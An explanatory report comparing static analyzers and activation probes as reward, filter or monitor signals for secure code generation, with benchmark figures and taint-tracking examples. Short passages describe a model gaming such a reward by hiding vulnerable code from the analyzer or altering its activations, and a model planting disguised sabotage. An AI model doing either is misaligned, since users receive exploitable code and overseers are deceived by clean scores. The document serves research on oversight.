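# Internal feature detectors and static analyzers as signals for training models to write secure code

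## What are the two signals, and what would they be used for?

Language models write a growing share of software, and some of that code contains mistakes an attacker could exploit. People who train these models or rely on their code would like an automatic signal of whether a piece of code is probably secure. A static analyzer produces such a signal by inspecting the program's text without running it. An internal detector produces one from the numbers a language model computes while it reads or writes the code.

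The following Python function looks up a user in a database by name.

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query)
```

It works for most names, although an O'Brien would break it, because the apostrophe ends the quoted text too early. An attacker can exploit the same weakness. Someone who types `' OR '1'='1` into the name field makes the program send the command `SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'`. The second condition holds for every row, so the database returns the whole table. Programmers call this SQL injection, after SQL, the language of database queries. The usual repair is a placeholder:

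```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name,))
```

Here the database receives the command and the name separately and treats the name as plain data, whatever characters it contains.

In the first version, a static analyzer would typically trace the text in `name` into the command string and on to `db.execute`, then report the line number and the type of flaw. It would report nothing for the second version, because `name` never enters the command string. To apply an internal detector, an engineer runs the same function through a language model and puts some of the model's internal numbers into a small formula. The formula produces a single score, perhaps 0.8 for the joined string and 0.3 for the placeholder, without a line number or a reason. But the engineer can compute this score before the model finishes writing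 the line.

### Vulnerabilities, accidental and deliberate

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to break a security property of a program, in this case the secrecy of the user table. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a catalogue of types of flaw, in which SQL injection is CWE-089. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) register lists disclosed vulnerabilities in particular software, each labelled with one or more CWE types. For example, CVE-2024-34078 is a vulnerability in html-sanitizer, a library that strips dangerous markup out of web text. The library cleaned the text before converting full-width look-alike characters into ordinary ones, so a script written in full-width characters passed the cleaning and then turned back into live code (Compagna, 2026, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*). This vulnerability's type is CWE-79, cross-site scripting, in which an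 attacker's script runs in another person's browser.

Most of the insecure code that language models write is unintentional. For example, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, a model that edits files and runs commands by itself, that had to write the password check for the web framework Django. Its function accepted and rejected passwords correctly, but it returned immediately when an account had no usable password. The secure version runs a dummy check in that case to keep the response time nearly constant. An attacker could use the difference in response time to learn which usernames exist.

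Deliberately malicious code is a separate problem, because whoever plants a flaw, human or model, has a reason to disguise it. A detector trained on accidental flaws was not trained on disguised ones, so a good result on accidental flaws is weak evidence that it would catch sabotage. The measurements below all concern accidental flaws.

### Activations, features and reinforcement learning

A language model splits text into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A feature is a pattern or direction in that space that corresponds to a concept.

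Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, treat a concept as a property that can change on its own, as a recipe's language does when it is translated from English to German. To find a direction that separates secure from insecure code, they averaged a model's activations on each kind and took the difference. When they tracked this direction during generation, they found that the activations often indicated a flaw as the model was writing it, yet the model wrote it anyway. If that holds up, a model's activations contain security information that is not visible in its output, which is the main attraction of an internal detector.

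In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent this way in *SecureVibe*, with eight attempts at each task. An attempt scored −1 if it produced no code change, −0.75 if the change would not apply to the project, −0.5 if the code failed both the functional and the security tests, 0.5 if it passed only the functional tests, and 1 if it passed both.

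The model's update depends on how each attempt's reward compares with the rest of its group. The procedure subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts work, but only four are also secure, so four earn a reward of 1 and four earn 0.5. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the secure attempts score +1 and the others −1. Training then makes the model more likely to write whatever the four secure attempts had in common, even if it had nothing to do with security. If all eight earn the same reward, the group provides no training signal, and Wang and colleagues discard it.

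### Reward, filter and monitor

A static analyzer or an internal detector could replace the security tests in that scheme. The joined string would score 0.5 and the placeholder 1 without anyone writing a test for this particular hole, which would save considerable work. Zhao and colleagues started with more than 20,000 past security fixes and ended with 186 tasks after restricting themselves to suitable Python projects with usable tests. An analyzer doesn't need those tests and runs on any code in a language it supports.

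Developers can also use a signal to filter training data, scoring the examples and removing those that look insecure. This is a gentler and perhaps weaker intervention. Wang and colleagues used a very clean filter, training one version of their agent only on solutions that had passed both functional and security tests. That version completed more tasks, but it did not reliably write more secure code. They explain that the agent picked up the habits of working code without learning to look for security problems.

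The remaining use is as a monitor, which flags finished code for review and never feeds into training. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, proposes one for teams that buy their coding agent from a company. Such a team cannot read the agent's activations because the company does not release the model. But the team can run the agent's code through a second, openly available model and apply a probe, a small classifier trained on activations, to that model's activations. Wiryadi tested probes on five open models but has not yet connected one to a working agent.

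These uses differ greatly in how strongly they select for code that scores well on the signal. A reward pushes the model toward high-scoring code at every training step, while a filter selects only once, before training starts. A monitor doesn't push the model toward high-scoring code unless someone later trains the model on its alarms. A detector could therefore be good enough to direct a reviewer's attention but still be a poor training signal.

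### How often AI-written code is vulnerable

How often models write secure code depends heavily on the tasks and on who judges the result. The security company Veracode gives models ordinary programming requests that don't mention security. In July, its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reported an average pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models. By October, the average had risen to 62%, and the two best models reached 73% (Veracode, 2026). Vonk's *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (2026) broke down the October results by type of flaw. Models avoided SQL injection, the flaw in the example above, in 83.7% of cases, but avoided cross-site scripting in only 18%. The overall failure rate of 38% therefore depends as much on Veracode's choice of four flaw types as on the models.

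*Broken by Default* (2026) also shows that the vulnerability rate depends on the kind of code requested. It gave seven somewhat older models 500 prompts each and judged 55.8% of the outputs vulnerable overall, but the rate for integer arithmetic was 87%.

Models can still write flawed code when asked for secure code. In *SecureForge*, Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026) told leading models to write secure production code and named the weaknesses to avoid. The static analyzer Semgrep still found a flaw 23% of the time, and 12.7% of outputs were flawed but passed their unit tests. The 23% probably overstates the everyday rate, because the researchers built their prompts by searching for harmless requests that lead to flawed code.

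Tests that run the code show worse results for agents working inside large projects. Zhao and colleagues took features that human programmers had once implemented insecurely, removed them, and asked agents to write them again. The security company Endor Labs runs an extended version, the *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, with 200 tasks from 108 Python projects. The original fixes are public, so a model may remember them, and confirmed cases do not count toward the score (Compagna, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*). This correction lowered Claude Opus 5's share of secure solutions from 46.4% to 32.4%. The newest entry, Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*, leaves out 63 remembered solutions.

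| Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working code | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet (2025) | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% | Endor Labs |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% | Compagna |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 87.2% | 36.9% | 58% | Compagna |
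| Claude Code, Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 64.8% | 36.9% | 43% | Endor Labs |

The first row uses the original task set, so it is only roughly comparable with the rest. The improvement in the last row is also doubtful, because removing so many remembered solutions lowered the first column while the second stayed level with Fable 5.1. Still, the share of tasks with a secure solution has about tripled in a year. The problem extends beyond Python. On 105 C and C++ tasks, *SecureVibeBench* (2026) found that the best agent it tested produced correct and secure code 23.8% of the time.

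All of these tasks invite mistakes, unlike most ordinary code. *SWE-chat* (2026) ran Semgrep on real projects before and after each batch of changes. The analyzer reported 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when agents wrote the code with little human involvement, compared with 0.12 when people worked alone. Individual types of flaw are uncommon too. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found hardcoded passwords or keys in 0.5% to 3.3% of the changes that agents proposed, depending on the agent, and in 2.2% of those that humans proposed.

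### Why rarity matters

If functions average 20 lines, 0.47 findings per 1,000 lines is about nine findings per 1,000 functions. Semgrep misses some flaws, so suppose the true number is 20 flaws per 1,000 functions.

Now run a detector over those 1,000 functions. Its recall is the share of real vulnerabilities that raise an alarm, and its false positive rate is the share of secure functions that raise one. With a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 20%, it catches 14 of the 20 vulnerable functions and also flags 196 of the 980 secure ones. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 14 out of 210, or about 7%. A reviewer would read fifteen flagged functions for each real hole and would never see the other six. In general, with recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and a share *p* of vulnerable code,

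$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

On a test set that is half vulnerable, the same detector has a precision of 78%. Researchers often build such test sets from pairs of flawed and fixed functions, and the resulting figures are a poor guide to performance on ordinary code. In the example, the false positive rate would have to fall from 20% to 1.4%, at the same recall, for even half the alarms to be correct.

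Many studies of internal detectors instead report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen vulnerable sample gets a higher score than a randomly chosen secure one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The AUROC does not depend on how rare vulnerable code is, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but easy to misread. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, the detector with 7% precision has an AUROC of about 0.83. Wiryadi's probes reached 0.77 to 0.85 on the types of flaw they had trained on.

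The rarity of insecure code causes the most trouble when a detector monitors everyday code. For training, developers can choose tasks on which half the working solutions are insecure, so most penalties fall on insecure code. But the detector would still penalize one in five secure solutions, and if it always flags the same harmless coding habits, the model will learn to drop them.

### Accuracy before and after optimization

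The usefulness of either signal depends first on how accurate it is before anyone optimizes against it. The accuracy of the two signals is less independent than it appears, because most internal detectors are trained on labels from static analyzers or past bug fixes. If an analyzer misses a type of flaw, code with that flaw may be labeled secure in the detector's training data.

The signal's usefulness also depends on how accurate it stays once a model has trained to satisfy it. A model could earn its reward by switching to the placeholder. It could also move the string-joining into a helper function that the analyzer fails to follow, or learn to produce activations that no longer resemble those of insecure code. In either of the last two cases, the attacker's `' OR '1'='1` would still work, but the signal would be the same in all three. Einstein and colleagues used Semgrep's results to search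 for better standing instructions to a model, and cut the rate of flagged code by up to 48% on new tasks. They also measured that rate with Semgrep, so some of the drop could be insecure code that Semgrep fails to flag.

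## How does a static analyzer decide that code is insecure?

Whether an analyzer misses insecure code depends on what it checks. Some tools look only for suspicious patterns in the code's text. Others follow data through the program, or calculate limits on everything the program could do when it runs.

### Pattern rules

Bandit, a free analyzer for Python, turns each file into a syntax tree, which records how expressions and statements nest inside one another, and runs small checks on parts of the tree. Its check for SQL injection, *B608*, flags strings that resemble SQL commands and that the program builds from pieces. The first version of `find_user` matches because it joins a string starting with `SELECT` to a variable. Bandit would report that line with low confidence, or with medium confidence if the joining happened inside the call to `execute`.

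The check doesn't depend on where `name` comes from. If the programmer had set it to `"admin"` one line earlier, the code would be harmless, but Bandit would still flag it. Pattern rules work best for flaws that are visible in one place, such as a password written into the code.

### Taint tracking

To avoid that false alarm, an analyzer has to check whether an attacker can influence the string. According to a reply on GitHub's issue tracker, GitHub's analyzer CodeQL flags a string as an SQL injection only if data from a user enters the string and the string reaches a place where the program runs it as a query.

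This technique is called taint tracking. Data that an attacker may control is called tainted. A source is a place where tainted data enters the program, and a sink is an operation that tainted data would make dangerous. A sanitizer is a step that makes the data safe, so the tracking stops there. CodeQL comes with ready-made sources, such as network input, and sinks, such as calls that execute SQL. GitHub's *Analyzing data flow in Python* shows how to write rules with them.

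Ordinary data-flow analysis follows a value only while it stays the same. Taint tracking also follows whatever the program derives from it: if `x` is tainted and `y = x + 1`, then `y` is tainted too (GitHub's *About data flow analysis* uses this example). Suppose a web page calls the first version of `find_user`:

```python
@app.route("/user")
def show_user():
    name = request.args["name"]
    return str(find_user(db, name))
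```

The analysis then runs as follows:

1. `request.args["name"]` holds text from a web request, which is on the list of sources. The analyzer marks it as tainted.
2. The assignment passes the taint to `name`, and the call passes it on to the parameter of `find_user`. Following data from one function into another takes more time and memory than staying inside one function, and is less precise.
3. `"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"` creates a new string. Part of it came from tainted data, so the whole string is tainted, and so is `query`.
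4. `db.execute(query)` runs its first argument as SQL, which makes that argument a sink, provided the analyzer recognizes `db` as a database connection. Tainted data has reached a sink without passing a sanitizer, and the analyzer reports the line along with the path from step 1.

In the placeholder version, `name` still reaches `db.execute`, but as the second argument, which the database treats as data. A rule can therefore mark only the first argument as the sink, which Semgrep also allows, so that the analyzer doesn't flag the repaired code.

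This precision can make a rule miss vulnerable code. GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources* includes a version in which the programmer has put quotation marks around the placeholder. The database library adds its own pair, the opening marks cancel out, and the injection works again. A rule that checks only the first argument would not flag this code because the tainted name is still in the second.

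### A missed flaw and a false alarm

*Getting started with CodeQL, GitHub's declarative static analyzer for security* (Hurlin, 2025) describes a small web application that passes a field from a request straight to `sarge.run`, a function that runs text as an operating-system command. Hurlin sent it `ls`, the command that lists files, and the server ran it. An attacker could have sent a command that deletes files. CodeQL's standard Python rules missed this vulnerability and reported only an unused variable.

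CodeQL relies on models, which describe what each library function does with its inputs, rather than reading the source code of the libraries a program uses. Hurlin picked `sarge` because it is obscure enough to have no model. Internally, `sarge` calls a standard Python function that is a sink, but CodeQL's tracking does not reach that call. After Hurlin added a short rule naming the first argument of `sarge.run` as a sink, CodeQL found the flaw.

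A false alarm can arise in a similar way, from a sanitizer that the analyzer doesn't recognize:

```python
def letters_only(text):
    if not text.isalpha():
        raise ValueError("letters only")
    return text
```

A programmer who calls `find_user(db, letters_only(name))` has prevented the injection, though crudely. `letters_only` rejects `' OR '1'='1` because it contains quotation marks and spaces, but it also rejects the name O'Brien. It returns acceptable text unchanged, so an analyzer with no entry for the function tracks the taint through it and reports an injection that nobody can carry out.

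The programmer can silence the alarm by declaring `letters_only` a sanitizer, but such declarations can also hide real vulnerabilities. The cleaning function in html-sanitizer, the library with the full-width-character flaw, is the kind of function that a rule would list as a sanitizer, and the analyzer would then stop tracking the data before reaching the vulnerability.

Gaps like these account for many of analyzers' mistakes. Cui, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers*, examined 80 misses and 270 false alarms that the developers of three Java analyzers had confirmed and fixed. In 29% of cases, the tool did not handle some language feature or library. In another 36%, a rule lacked a particular case, such as an entry on a list of safe exceptions. Errors in data-flow analysis caused only three of the 350.

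Some of these mistakes depended on trivial differences in how the code was written. One rule in the analyzer PMD caught the condition `a > 8` but missed `a > 3 + 5`. Another wrongly warned that a program never closed a database resource, because PMD did not recognize `nonNull(x)` as a check that `x` is not null. Writing `x != null` instead removed the warning. Many rules in these tools concern general code quality, so the percentages may differ for security rules.

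### Abstract interpretation

Taint tracking records only whether each value is tainted, but some flaws depend on the value itself. For instance, if a C program writes past the end of an array, an attacker may be able to overwrite neighboring memory. To rule this out, an analyzer has to show that the index stays within the array in every possible run.

Nobody can try every run of a program. Cousot explains in *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* that abstract interpretation instead examines a larger but simpler set that is certain to contain every real run. For example, the analyzer might record only the smallest and largest value that each variable can take. If nothing in the larger set reaches a forbidden state, no real run does either, so the analyzer has proved that the flaw is absent.

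The drawback of this method is false alarms. *Abstract Interpretation* (Urban, 2025) compares it to rounding up prices. Four items that cost $75.60 in total come to $90 when each price is rounded up. A shopper with $100 can be sure of having enough, but one with $80 would be wrongly warned of falling short.

The same thing happens in code. Suppose `n` is between 0 and 9, and the program sets `k = 9 - n`, then writes to position `n + k` of an array whose positions run from 0 to 9. The position is always 9, which is safe. An analyzer that stores only ranges finds that `k` is also between 0 and 9, calculates that `n + k` could be as high as 18, and raises an alarm. It could avoid this false alarm by also storing the relation between `n` and `k`, but that takes more computation.

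The extra work is worthwhile for some software. Astrée, an analyzer built on abstract interpretation, reports every possible error of the types it covers and reached zero false alarms on the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340. Flight-control code is a favorable case because it avoids many features that make ordinary programs hard to analyze.

Security analyzers most commonly use data-flow analysis, mostly in the form of taint tracking. Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026), in *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, surveyed 246 security analyzers from the research literature and found that 169 use data-flow analysis, 40 use pattern matching, and 19 track the possible values of variables.

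### Rice's theorem

Better lists and more computation can't remove every mistake. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, concerns what programs do when they run, as opposed to how their text looks. Take any such property that some programs have and others lack. No automatic method can tell correctly, for every program, whether it has the property. Vulnerability to SQL injection is one of these properties, and a small example shows why:

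```python
def lookup(db, name):
    long_calculation()
    return find_user(db, name)
```

Assume that `long_calculation` never touches the database. Then `lookup` is vulnerable if `long_calculation` finishes, and harmless if it runs forever, because the program never reaches the injection. With a perfect analyzer, anyone could find out whether any calculation finishes by putting it in place of `long_calculation` and checking whether the analyzer flags `lookup`. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for all calculations, so a perfect analyzer can't exist.

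Every automatic analyzer must therefore miss a flaw, raise a false alarm or give no answer on at least some programs. A typical taint tracker reports `lookup` without checking whether the calculation finishes, so it raises a false alarm if the calculation runs forever. The theorem also applies to internal detectors, since they are automatic too. But it doesn't establish how often mistakes occur, so an analyzer could still be right about nearly every program that people write.

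### Soundness and completeness

Xie, Naik and colleagues, in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, call a bug finder sound if it detects all possible errors of a certain class. A complete one raises no false alarms. For the flaws it covers, a sound analyzer thus has a recall of 100%, and a complete one has a precision of 100%. Either is easy to achieve alone: a tool that flags every function is sound, and a tool that flags nothing is complete. Rice's theorem rules out having both in a tool that always gives an answer. (For tools that run the program, the usage flips. Smaragdakis (2016) points out that a sound dynamic analysis is typically one that warns only of true bugs.)

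Most commercial tools are neither sound nor complete. *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015) reports that all known realistic tools for analyzing whole programs deliberately ignore some possible behavior. A standard example is `eval` in JavaScript, which runs text as code. The text could do anything, so a sound analyzer would have to allow for every possible behavior and would overwhelm its users with alarms. Practical tools often treat `eval` as doing nothing unless they can work out the text in advance.

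*A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010), an account by the developers of the analyzer Coverity, explains the commercial reasons. When more than about 30% of alarms were false, customers started to ignore the tool, and real bugs got lost among the false alarms. The developers aimed for a rate below 20%, and usually accepted missing some real bugs to reach it. They even dropped checks that found real bugs if the alarms were hard to explain, because users dismissed alarms they didn't understand as false. Xie and colleagues expected sound tools to be adopted mainly where one missed bug could be catastrophic, and Astrée fits that prediction.

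These compromises make sense for human readers, who lose patience with false alarms and rarely notice a missed vulnerability. They work less well in a training reward, because a model can learn to earn reward with insecure code that the analyzer misses.

### Flaws that depend on the program's purpose

The following function deletes an invoice for any user who has logged in:

```python
@app.post("/invoice/<int:number>/delete")
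@login_required
def delete_invoice(number):
    db.execute("DELETE FROM invoices WHERE id = ?", (number,))
    return "Deleted"
```

A web application might delete an invoice by its ID without checking who owns it. The query uses a placeholder, so there is no SQL injection. This may be exactly what the company wants if only its accountants have accounts, but if customers have accounts too, any customer can delete everyone else's invoices. Whether the code is insecure depends on the company's policy, which may not be written down anywhere. Similarly, leaving out Django's dummy password check, which helps hide whether a username exists, matters only if usernames are supposed to be secret.

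Before an analyzer can prove that a program never enters a forbidden state, someone must specify which states are forbidden. Missing authorization is therefore hard to detect with general rules, though not impossible with specialized ones. Access control comes up in 24 of the papers that Hermann and colleagues surveyed. Tools that analyze it often check that a permission test comes before a sensitive operation, but someone must still specify or infer which operations are sensitive and who may perform them. Coverage is patchy even for flaws that are easier to specify. Together, the surveyed tools detect 161 CWE types, but each tool detects only 2.75 on average.

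### The output as a training signal

Given the same code, version and settings, an analyzer normally produces the same alarms every time, so identical attempts in training would earn identical rewards. Coverity's developers banned randomization, although it would have solved several of their technical problems, because customers insisted on repeatable results. A new version can change the alarms, however. One Coverity customer had fixed about 1,200 of 2,400 reported errors, but the newer version they then installed reported 3,600. Scores from different stages of a training run are comparable only if they come from the same version of the analyzer.

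Engineers can also see why an alarm was raised, because CodeQL can report the path from source to sink along with the line and the type of flaw. They might find, for example, that the path runs through `letters_only` and the alarm is false. A training program could also penalize only the flagged line instead of the whole attempt.

The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret. A tool finds no bugs in code it can't check, which Coverity's developers call the fundamental law of bug finding. If an analyzer skips a file it can't parse, the result can look the same as for clean code, so a reward program has to test separately for parse failures.

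A static analyzer's rules stay the same while the model learns. In 240 of the 246 surveyed papers, the checks were written into the analyzer's code. An internal detector that reads the model in training is less stable, because every update to the model can change the activations. But the analyzer's gaps also stay the same, so without a model of `sarge`, CodeQL would still miss the call to `sarge.run` at the end of training.

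## How many vulnerabilities do static analyzers catch, and how many alarms are false?

A single analyzer usually catches between a tenth and a half of the known vulnerabilities in real programs. The share of alarms that are false varies even more, from almost none to about 95%. Much of this variation arises because researchers test different programs and define a catch differently.

### Programs written as tests

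An analyzer is easiest to score on programs written for the purpose, because their author knows where the flaws are. The best-known collection is the Juliet test suite from NIST, the US standards agency. Of the papers Hermann and colleagues surveyed, 17 used NIST's collection and three used the OWASP Benchmark, a similar suite for web applications.

Juliet consists of short methods that each contain or avoid a particular type of flaw. One pair covers CWE-209, error messages that reveal sensitive information. The flawed method catches an error and prints the stack trace, a list of the program's internal calls, to the console. The safe method prints "Unsupported operation error" instead.

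Esposito, Falaschi and Falessi (2024), in *An Extensive Comparison of Static Application Security Testing Tools*, ran eight Java analyzers on Juliet's methods for 112 types of flaw. They matched each tool's warnings to CWE types by hand, and counted a flaw as found only if the tool reported the right type. According to their documentation, the eight tools together cover 79 of the 112 types, but in the test they found examples of only 38. One tool, documented as covering 58 types, found examples of nine.

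Among the flaw types a tool could detect, misses were a bigger problem than false alarms. The best tool raised virtually no false alarms and found 58% of the flaws. The tool with the next-best precision, 93%, found only 17%. These recall figures exclude the flaw types each tool never detected, so recall over the whole suite would be much lower.

The high precision is harder to generalize to ordinary software. About a third of the methods for a typical flaw type contained the flaw, a far larger share than in everyday code. The methods are also short and may be trivial, as Esposito and colleagues acknowledge, so they contain little else that a tool could flag by mistake.

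### Known vulnerabilities in real programs

Static analyzers usually do worse on real vulnerabilities from the CVE register than on synthetic tests. Li (2023) compared seven Java tools in *Comparison and Evaluation on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Java*. The tools did well on synthetic tests, but even combined they missed 70.9% of real vulnerabilities. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner tested analyzers on 192 vulnerabilities from 27 C projects, and the analyzers missed between 47% and 80% of them. Bennett and colleagues measured detection rates of 11.2% to 26.5% for individual tools in 2024, according to the review of earlier work in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* by Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026).

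CodeQL finds about the same share of vulnerabilities as these tools, but it also raises many other alarms. *QLCoder* (2025) reports that CodeQL's standard rules found 20% of 130 CVEs, with an average precision of 5.5%. Each rule looks for a whole category of flaw, so in a large project it can raise many alarms besides the one that matches the CVE. Some of those may be real vulnerabilities that nobody has registered, in which case the true precision is higher than 5.5%.

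In a much smaller test, *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) ran the free version of Semgrep on four WordPress plugins, each with a known vulnerability. Semgrep found none of the four vulnerabilities, though it reported 19 other issues. A language model found three. Four plugins are too few to estimate a detection rate, and Semgrep might have done better with better rules.

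Studies of general bugs report even lower detection rates. According to Cui and colleagues, Habib and Pradel ran three Java analyzers on 594 real bugs in 2018 and found 4.5% of them. *A Comprehensive Study on Quality Assurance Tools for Java* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested six tools on 1,425 bugs and found detection rates from 0.3% to 10.2%. Most of the bugs missed in such studies either match no rule or depend on what the particular program is meant to do, so these figures are a poor guide to how well a security rule works on the type of flaw it targets.

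Analyzers do not always perform worse on real programs than on synthetic ones. *A Comprehensive Study on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Android* (2024) found no significant difference in performance between the two. Most of the flaws in both sets were misuses of sensitive Android functions, which look much the same in a short example as in a finished app. So when analyzers move from synthetic to real programs, they probably lose less accuracy on flaws that are visible in one place than on flaws that depend on distant parts of a program.

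### The same file before and after a fix

A catch in these studies may be an alarm about something else near the flaw. Rerunning the analyzer on the repaired code can help show this, because only an alarm about the flaw should disappear.

Tang and colleagues ran static analyzers on 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ projects, half from before a security fix and half from after one. They used several versions of CodeQL and of Infer, an analyzer from Facebook, and one version of Semgrep. They counted a snapshot as flagged if a tool raised at least one relevant alarm in the files that the fix changed.

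| Analyzer and release year | Vulnerable snapshots flagged | Fixed snapshots flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2021 | 7.1% | 7.5% | 0.498 |
| CodeQL, 2024 | 13.1% | 13.0% | 0.501 |
| CodeQL, 2026 | 20.7% | 21.3% | 0.497 |
| Infer, 2021 | 3.6% | 3.7% | 0.499 |
| Infer, 2024 | 10.2% | 5.1% | 0.526 |
| Infer, 2026 | 8.5% | 8.9% | 0.498 |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% | 0.495 |

Tang and colleagues tested the analyzers on both vulnerable and fixed code, and only the 2024 release of Infer did noticeably better than guessing. CodeQL's recall nearly tripled between 2021 and 2026, but so did the number of fixed snapshots it flagged. Semgrep's recall of 46.5% is among the highest in the literature, but it flagged fixed code at a similar rate. A single generic rule produced 63% of the Semgrep alarms that counted.

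For example, developers fixed a vulnerability in HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers, by making it reject an empty Content-Length header, the field that states how long a message is. CodeQL's 2024 release raised an alarm in the same file, but about a possible arithmetic overflow in a line that the fix didn't change. The alarm was unrelated to the vulnerability, yet it counted as a correct detection before the fix and as a false alarm after it.

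The results show that you can tell almost nothing from an alarm in a file about whether a particular vulnerability is still there. This is a severe test, since the versions before and after the fix often differ by only a few lines. An alarm that remains after the fix may also point to a different, real flaw. The results therefore don't show that nearly all the alarms were worthless, and a reviewer might still do well to start with the flagged files.

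The study also measured how often an analysis fails without any obvious sign. Every Semgrep run reported success, but 79% had recorded a parsing problem or a rule timeout, and 113 runs had scanned no files. Many of Infer's apparent successes came from incomplete copies of the project. The 2026 release of CodeQL typically took 73 seconds per analysis, but the slowest 5% of analyses took more than 55 minutes. A reward program therefore has to test for timeouts as well as parse failures.

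### Code written by a language model

The evidence closest to a training reward comes from *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026). Firouzi and Ghafari used 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o, ten for each of 108 tasks. Each task was designed to invite one type of flaw, and the model criticized and revised its own code before submitting it. One reviewer checked every program for that flaw. A second independently checked 108 of them, and the two agreed almost completely. The reviewers judged 39% of the programs vulnerable.

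| Rule for flagging a program | Recall | Precision | Secure programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL flags it | 34% | 67% | 11% |
| Semgrep flags it | 54% | 52% | 32% |
| Both flag it | 30% | 76% | 6% |
| Either flags it | 58% | 50% | 36% |

The recall and precision figures in the first three rows are from Firouzi and Ghafari, and the other numbers are calculated from them. CodeQL missed about two-thirds of the vulnerable programs. Semgrep caught more, but nearly half its alarms were false. Used as a yes-or-no score, each tool has an AUROC slightly above 0.6, so they differ mainly in how often they raise an alarm.

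Semgrep passed 60% of the programs, and the reviewers considered 61% secure. These figures are close only because Semgrep's misses and false alarms happened to be about equally common. An analyzer can therefore estimate reasonably well how often a model writes insecure code while being wrong about many individual programs. On another model or set of tasks, the errors might not cancel out.

Analyzer errors matter for the rest of the literature because it relies heavily on analyzers to evaluate code. Firouzi and Ghafari reviewed nine studies of code generation from 2025. Eight scored the code with static analyzers, and four of those eight included no manual inspection.

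The reviewers looked only for the flaw each task made likely, so some programs in the secure group may contain other flaws. Vulnerable programs are also far more common among these programs than in everyday code. In the earlier example of 20 vulnerable functions in 1,000, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 6% for CodeQL and about 3% for Semgrep. These figures are probably too low, because most ordinary functions contain less suspicious-looking code than these programs do.

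### Why recall figures differ so widely

Researchers use very different standards for what counts as catching a vulnerability. Tang and colleagues accept any relevant alarm in a changed file. Esposito and colleagues require the right type of flaw, and other studies require the right line. For example, *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* (2019) found that the Java analyzer SpotBugs flagged the faulty line for about 12% of bugs fixed by changing one statement. The researchers had turned on even its lowest-confidence warnings, and SpotBugs reported more than 200 million possible bugs. *Automatic Static Bug Detection for Machine Learning Libraries* (2023) describes another study, in which SpotBugs found only one bug in a sample of 320 cases.

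Counting alarms is also difficult, because one mistake can trigger several. *Supporting Error Chains in Static Analysis for Precise Evaluation Results* (Wickert, Schlichtig and colleagues, 2024) describes a Java program that encrypts a file with DES, an outdated cipher. An analyzer reports seven errors, but fixing them requires changing the code in only four places. The choice of DES makes the key insecure, the insecure key makes the encryption insecure, and the tool reports each step as an error. Wickert and colleagues found at least one such chain of errors in half of the projects where their tool reported anything.

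Depending on the study, this program could count as one vulnerable file, four mistakes or seven correct alarms. Analyzers also tend to report where a flaw shows up, which may not be where a programmer has to fix it, so a study that compares alarms with the lines changed in a fix will count some correct alarms as misses.

Recall also depends on which flaws a study includes. Taint trackers do best on SQL injection and similar flaws, so the same tool has higher recall in a study limited to those than in one that also includes missing permission checks. Liu and colleagues note that earlier work by Thung and others, with different bugs and methods, suggested that several tools together could report most bugs, whereas the tools Habib and Pradel tested missed 95.5%.

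Some studies give the analyzer a whole project and others only a fragment. Ceka, Valecha and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM Prompting Serve as a Proxy for Static Analysis*, tested four analyzers, including CodeQL and Semgrep, on fragments of real code from before and after security fixes. On command injection, the analyzers' main result was a recall of 6.3% and a precision of 40%. For null-pointer errors, which can crash a program, recall was 1.4%. The tools found no integer overflows or uses of memory after its release.

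These results are unsurprising for tools that track data. If an engineer gives CodeQL only `find_user`, without the web request that supplies the name, the tool has no source to track from. A reward program that checks one generated function at a time would therefore lose much of the benefit of taint tracking.

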